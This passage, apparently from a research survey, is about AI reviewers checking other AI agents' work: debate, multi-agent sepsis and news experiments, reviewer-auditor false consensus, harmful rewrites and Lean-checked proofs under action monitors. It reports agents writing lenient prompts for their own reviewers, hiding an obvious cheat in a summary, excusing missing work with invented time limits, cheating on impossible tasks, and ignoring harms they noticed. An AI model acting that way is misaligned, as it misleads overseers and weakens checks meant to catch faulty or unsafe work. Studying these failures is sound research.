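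Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on problems the generator hadn't trained on, using the solutions it wrote before it saw any critique, so the improvement doesn't depend on a critic finding mistakes for the generator to fix. This is some of the best evidence that review can lead a generator to do better work, because the training reward wasn't based on known correct answers.

However, the generator's prompt still included a warning that an opponent would look for every error and that a judge would rely on its explanation. The results don't show whether the generator would be as accurate without this warning. A developer could test this by removing it and scoring the generator on the same problems again.

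It is also unclear whether the improvement extends beyond mathematics. Kenton and colleagues want to try debate on tasks such as open-ended research and writing, and suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of correct answers. That judge could share the training judge's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did with the Llama model's refusals, so experts would still have to check a sample of the work.

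## Review inside teams of working agents

Many AI reviewers in daily use were not specially trained to find faults. A developer prompts an ordinary model to review the work of other agents, which are models that act over many steps by editing files, running commands and sending messages. The models do not change during the project, so the result depends on how the developer arranges the review.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in verification. Verification can fail because a check is missing, incomplete, or incorrect. For example, a team can review every part of a program without checking the program as a whole.

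### Responsibility for the whole result

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared teams of Claude agents with a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had 400 labelled patient records to work from. The researchers then ran the program on 100 other records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. In this scenario, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

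The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

A program that keeps to the budget can treat at most 14 of the 100 patients, so it misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to put first. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

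In the basic team, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's safety score was about 59 points below the single agent's, so the team missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

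Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each part before its coder could finish it. The reviewer was the manager, another coder, or a separate agent paired with that coder. They also tried each arrangement with a prompt that told reviewers to consider the safety and performance of the whole system. None of these six versions reliably closed the gap.

Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each change added to the basic team's safety score, with the single agent for comparison.

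| Arrangement | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 |
| Safety specification | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 |
| Safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 |
| Safety lead and specification | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 |
| Single agent | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 |

Teams reliably returned to the range of single agents only when they had both a safety lead and a specification. That range included single agents given an extra reminder about safety, so the combination did more than remind the agents that safety mattered.

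Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members of a group fail to act on a problem that each would have dealt with alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent ran the whole program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams than with single agents. Agents that noticed the harm sometimes left it to another agent, argued that it needed no fixing, or ignored it.

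Averaged over the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. This does not prove that those behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. The specification seems to have helped in another way, since its average benefit hardly changed in the same analysis, from 15 points to 14, and it did not lead agents to test more often. It probably made the coders more cautious within their own parts.

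Diffusion of responsibility may also explain why review did so little. A reviewer can be right to approve one part even though the assembled program sends sick patients home. But asking reviewers to consider the whole system was not enough, and neither was telling every coder to take responsibility for safety and fix any problem they saw. The safety lead, by contrast, was a single named agent with both the duty to check the finished program and the power to change it. The experiment did not vary duty and power separately, so we can't tell from it whether a safety lead who could only object would have done as well.

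The sepsis task tests which goal a team puts first, not how well it finds bugs. A program that stays within the budget but misses half the cases follows one instruction and breaks another, as does a program that catches the cases but exceeds the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one. Reviewers who failed to change a team's priorities might still have caught a booking function that refuses back-to-back meetings. They would be more likely to miss a fault that appears only when parts are combined, such as a booking function that uses local time with a calendar that stores Greenwich time.

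On a second task, the agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. With Mythos Preview, the team scored only 3 points below the single agent, but with the other four models it scored 12 to 17 points below. A small gap on one task therefore does not guarantee a small gap on another. Review was again unreliable. Combining a lead with a specification worked best, though with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap on this task. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share was not statistically significant.

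In the third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing factory waste to getting around sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, according to a model that scored them. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's. The researchers did not test review on these tasks, and all their models came from Anthropic.

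### Who commissions the review

In the sepsis experiment, the researchers set the rules for review. But on long projects, agents often start their own reviewers, so the generator can influence how strict its checker is. Ryan Greenblatt described the consequences in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much less critical. For the booking function, an agent might ask a reviewer to confirm that the code is ready instead of asking it to find a request that the code handles wrongly. When Greenblatt asked for a critical review and told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions of the work, the result was reasonable in fairly simple cases.

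Even then, an agent's write-up sometimes misled reviewers into thinking the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally when they had been told to look for that exact type of cheating. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it. Their opinion of a project could also be a poor guide to its progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better but had accomplished less.

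In one case, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score in different ways, then asked another agent to describe and merge their approaches. One approach got its high score through obvious cheating. The merging agent did not mention this, and Greenblatt spent time tuning the combined version. When Greenblatt asked directly about cheating, the agent immediately confirmed it, so it could identify the problem but had not reported it when asked for a description.

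Agents also argued with reviewers' findings. When a reviewer reported that part of a task was missing, the agent might call it future work or blame a time limit that did not exist. AI reviewers often accepted these excuses. Agents responded much more readily to a person, even one who only hinted that something needed doing.

Reviewers' judgment also seemed somewhat worse on projects that had already used regular AI reviews to decide what to do next. Greenblatt suspects that these projects had adapted to one kind of review in ways that also made other kinds of review less accurate. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect.

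Putting a separate planning agent in charge helped. The planner checked what each worker had done and gave any missing parts to a new worker. For the problems Greenblatt worked on hardest, prompts and extra checks solved about 80% of one and 50% of another. In both cases, a person had to work out what was going wrong and design a fix.

These are one practitioner's observations, without a controlled comparison. Greenblatt often gives agents very difficult, hard-to-check tasks and leaves them to work alone for a long time. He expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary software. It was not always clear whether an agent had cut corners or lacked the ability to do better.

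According to Greenblatt, many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe that current models try to do what they should. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" in its safety report. Greenblatt, using only public documents, guessed that the model was somewhat better behaved, but not hugely. One reason was that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to.

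Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. The forecast covers tasks as hard for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt expected similar behaviour to persist on work very hard to check, such as questions on which experts disagree.

Later evidence suggests that newer models still have some of these problems. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for turns that end before the work is done, though this doesn't show how often that happens. In the sepsis experiment, when agents running on Mythos Preview worked in a team, they were less likely to fix a harm they had noticed.

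### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer that reads the generator's summary first may look for evidence that the summary is true. It can form its own view if it starts with the customer's instructions and the work itself. But even a reviewer with the right material may not notice what is missing from it.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested this with 15 code changes from which the researchers had removed part of the required logic. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the omissions, Qwen-2.5-32B 40%, GPT-4-Turbo 13% and Llama-3.1-8B 7%. When the researchers named the missing item, all four models confirmed every omission.

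A developer who already knows what is missing from the code has little need for a reviewer. But the developer could list the requirements in the customer's instructions and have the reviewer check the code for each one. Most would be present, so the developer would also need to measure how often the reviewer wrongly reports a requirement as missing.

Reviewers can also misread the evidence. In another example from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a reviewer rejected a correct change, saying the tests had failed, but the record it cited showed they had passed. It had mistaken the customer's description of the original bug for the result of testing the change. The smallest model made this mistake in 10 of 61 cases, and two larger ones never did. A program could prevent it by reading the test results and giving the reviewer a plain pass or fail.

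### When reviewers talk each other into agreement

A developer might add a second checker to examine the first one's review. Qiu and Gill (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Review*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. A generator writes the code, a reviewer comments on it, and a third agent, here called the auditor, checks the review for false or missing objections. The reviewer and auditor exchange messages until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds. The generator changes its code only after this exchange ends.

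On 105 programming problems, the generator solved 77% alone. Adding one reviewer left this at 77%, and adding two independent reviewers lowered it to 75%. A system with three reviewers and a fourth agent to combine their comments reached 82%. The setup with the reviewer and auditor did best, at 87%.

The same pair did worst when Qiu and Gill asked for reviews of 100 real code changes and compared the comments with those of human reviewers. Its F1 score was 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one reviewer alone. In one case, the auditor raised a real fault that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer answered confidently but cited no code, and the auditor gave in, so the final review left the fault out. In another, the reviewer listed several doubtful concerns, and the auditor accepted them all and added one more.

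Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*. The exchange normally ended in agreement, which either side could bring about by dropping a correct objection or accepting a weak one. A developer who saw only the final review would think two checkers had confirmed it.

Their remedy was to change the rules for disagreeing. The auditor now has to choose one of three responses:

1. It agrees with the review.
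2. It disagrees and cites code that contradicts one of the reviewer's objections.
3. It raises a concern without contradicting code, and the reviewer then has to cite code that settles the matter either way.

The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of any arrangement. However, Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same 100 changes, so the improvement may be smaller on new changes. The score also counted a valid objection as a mistake if no human reviewer had raised it.

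Agreement between similar models is weak evidence even when they never communicate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Qiu and Gill also tried the original arrangement on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The generator solved 71.6% alone and 75.2% with the reviewer and auditor, but the full arrangement used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one successful case, the reviewer accepted a repair that only covered up the symptom. The auditor objected, and the generator then corrected the code that caused the problem.

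In another case, the task was to add one option to a program that writes tables. The reviewer raised the possibility that someone might use a related function on its own, and the auditor did not reject this concern as irrelevant. The generator then made changes that nobody had requested and failed the hidden tests, although it had solved the task when working alone. An auditor that checks only whether a concern is plausible can let a review expand the task, so it also needs to check whether the instructions call for the change.

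### Reviewers that rewrite the work

A reviewer that can only object leaves the work intact until someone acts on the objection, but one that can rewrite it may replace a correct solution with a faulty one. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk on 116 medium and hard programming problems, using Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). One model wrote a draft, and the reviewer read it and wrote the final program. The reviewer could return the draft unchanged but could not run code.

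| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

Review by Codex made Claude's work significantly worse (p = .046), while review by either model significantly improved Codex's work.

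Whether such a review helps depends on how good the drafts are to begin with. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, F the share of wrong drafts the reviewer fixes, and B the share of right drafts it breaks. Then

change in the share of right programs = (1 − a)F − aB,

which is positive only if a < F / (F + B). When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, F was 30% and B was about 12%, so the review would have helped only if fewer than 71% of the drafts had been right. In fact, 91.4% were. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, the threshold was about 93%, well above Codex's 71.6%. These thresholds are rough, because Claude wrote only ten wrong drafts.

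Codex did find three solutions that Claude had missed. If a reliable set of tests had chosen between each draft and its rewrite, 109 of the 116 programs (94%) would have passed. The harm came from letting an untested rewrite replace the draft automatically.

The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer had to produce a complete program every time. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any change. In the cases they read, helpful reviews tended to repair one small fault, while harmful ones discarded a working method. For example, Codex replaced a correct way of tracking the median of a moving list with a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues did not count how often each kind of change occurred.

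In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang compares the result to a junior programmer rewriting a senior colleague's code, and advises always choosing a reviewer more capable than the writer. The results only partly support that rule. Codex improved its own drafts by 12.9 percentage points, although the reviewer was no more capable than the writer, while Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself. Xiang and colleagues think that while writing, Claude may already have caught most of the errors it could find, since it took 86 seconds per draft and Codex took 39.

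At least one of Claude's successes as a reviewer came only from removing formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading Codex's program, not from improving the code. The problems were also short and self-contained, so the figures may not apply to changes in a large codebase. Having Claude review Codex raised the average cost per problem from $0.19 to $0.44 and the time from 39 seconds to 112.

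### When a checker's error counts as a rejection

Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built a team of agents to search for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes, which let people communicate even when part of a message is lost. The agents wrote informal proofs, which a proof checker could not check, so three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged them. The system accepted a proof only if all three approved, and it counted a missing or unreadable verdict as a rejection.

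In three runs, twelve attempted proofs reached the judges. For ten of them, the Claude judge returned an error or a reply that the software couldn't read. The system would have rejected those ten proofs even if they had been correct. Nothing alerted the researchers during the runs, because a technical failure looked the same as a rejection in the stored verdicts.

Counting a judge's error as a rejection keeps an unchecked proof from getting through, and requiring three approvals guards against a lenient judge. Together, the two rules made it impossible to accept most of the proofs. Even if each judge independently failed only 5% of the time, at least one of the three would fail on about 14% of proofs. A system can avoid this problem by recording a missing verdict separately and asking that judge again.

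Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only judge would have reported a solution three times. No expert examined those three proofs, and nobody has since solved the problem. Ten of the twelve attempts came from a run in which Gemini also wrote the proofs, so its approvals may partly reflect a bias toward its own proofs.

The reviews also caused a problem in the system's library of *lemmas*, smaller results that later agents could reuse. The system collected lemmas from reviews as well as from proofs, and 24 of the 93 it added came from reviews of rejected proofs. In one review, a judge corrected an equation in a faulty argument, and the library stored the correction as if it were an established result about the codes.

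The same thing could happen with the booking function. A reviewer might write, "If back-to-back meetings clashed, the 10:00 request would have to be refused," to show that the code misreads the instructions. If the library keeps only the second half of that sentence, the next agent will learn the opposite of what the reviewer meant. In the proof search, 174 of the library's 1,469 answers to later questions cited at least one lemma from a review. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this made the proofs worse. They suggest labelling each lemma with the argument it came from and whether the judges had rejected that argument.

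### When a program can check the work

Mathematics written in Lean avoids many of these problems because the proof checker does not use the agents' descriptions of their work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical report, the agents also checked one another's statements of the smaller results they planned to prove. This review still matters because, as with program specifications, Lean cannot check whether a statement is the right one. For the theorem itself, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's mathematical library.

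Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a second attempt with 1,000 agents. One lead divided the work among 999 helpers, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. The researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the usual route and 47 results that the earlier team had proved. When an agent submitted a proof to the shared code, a grading program checked it.

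The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Anthropic also used a classifier to check every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor to review the agents' actions. Both checked whether the agents stayed within their limits, while Lean checked the mathematics.

The Fermat project's task suited a large team. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. In the Fermat project, an agent received a precise statement and had to return a proof of it, and another agent could use the result without trusting the agent that wrote it.

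The Fermat team was organised much like the sepsis team, with one agent dividing the work among many others. But it could not finish until the grader had accepted a proof of the theorem itself, whereas the sepsis team could finish without anyone running the assembled program. A developer can set the same requirement for the booking system by having software run the assembled program on hidden requests before any agent can mark the project complete.
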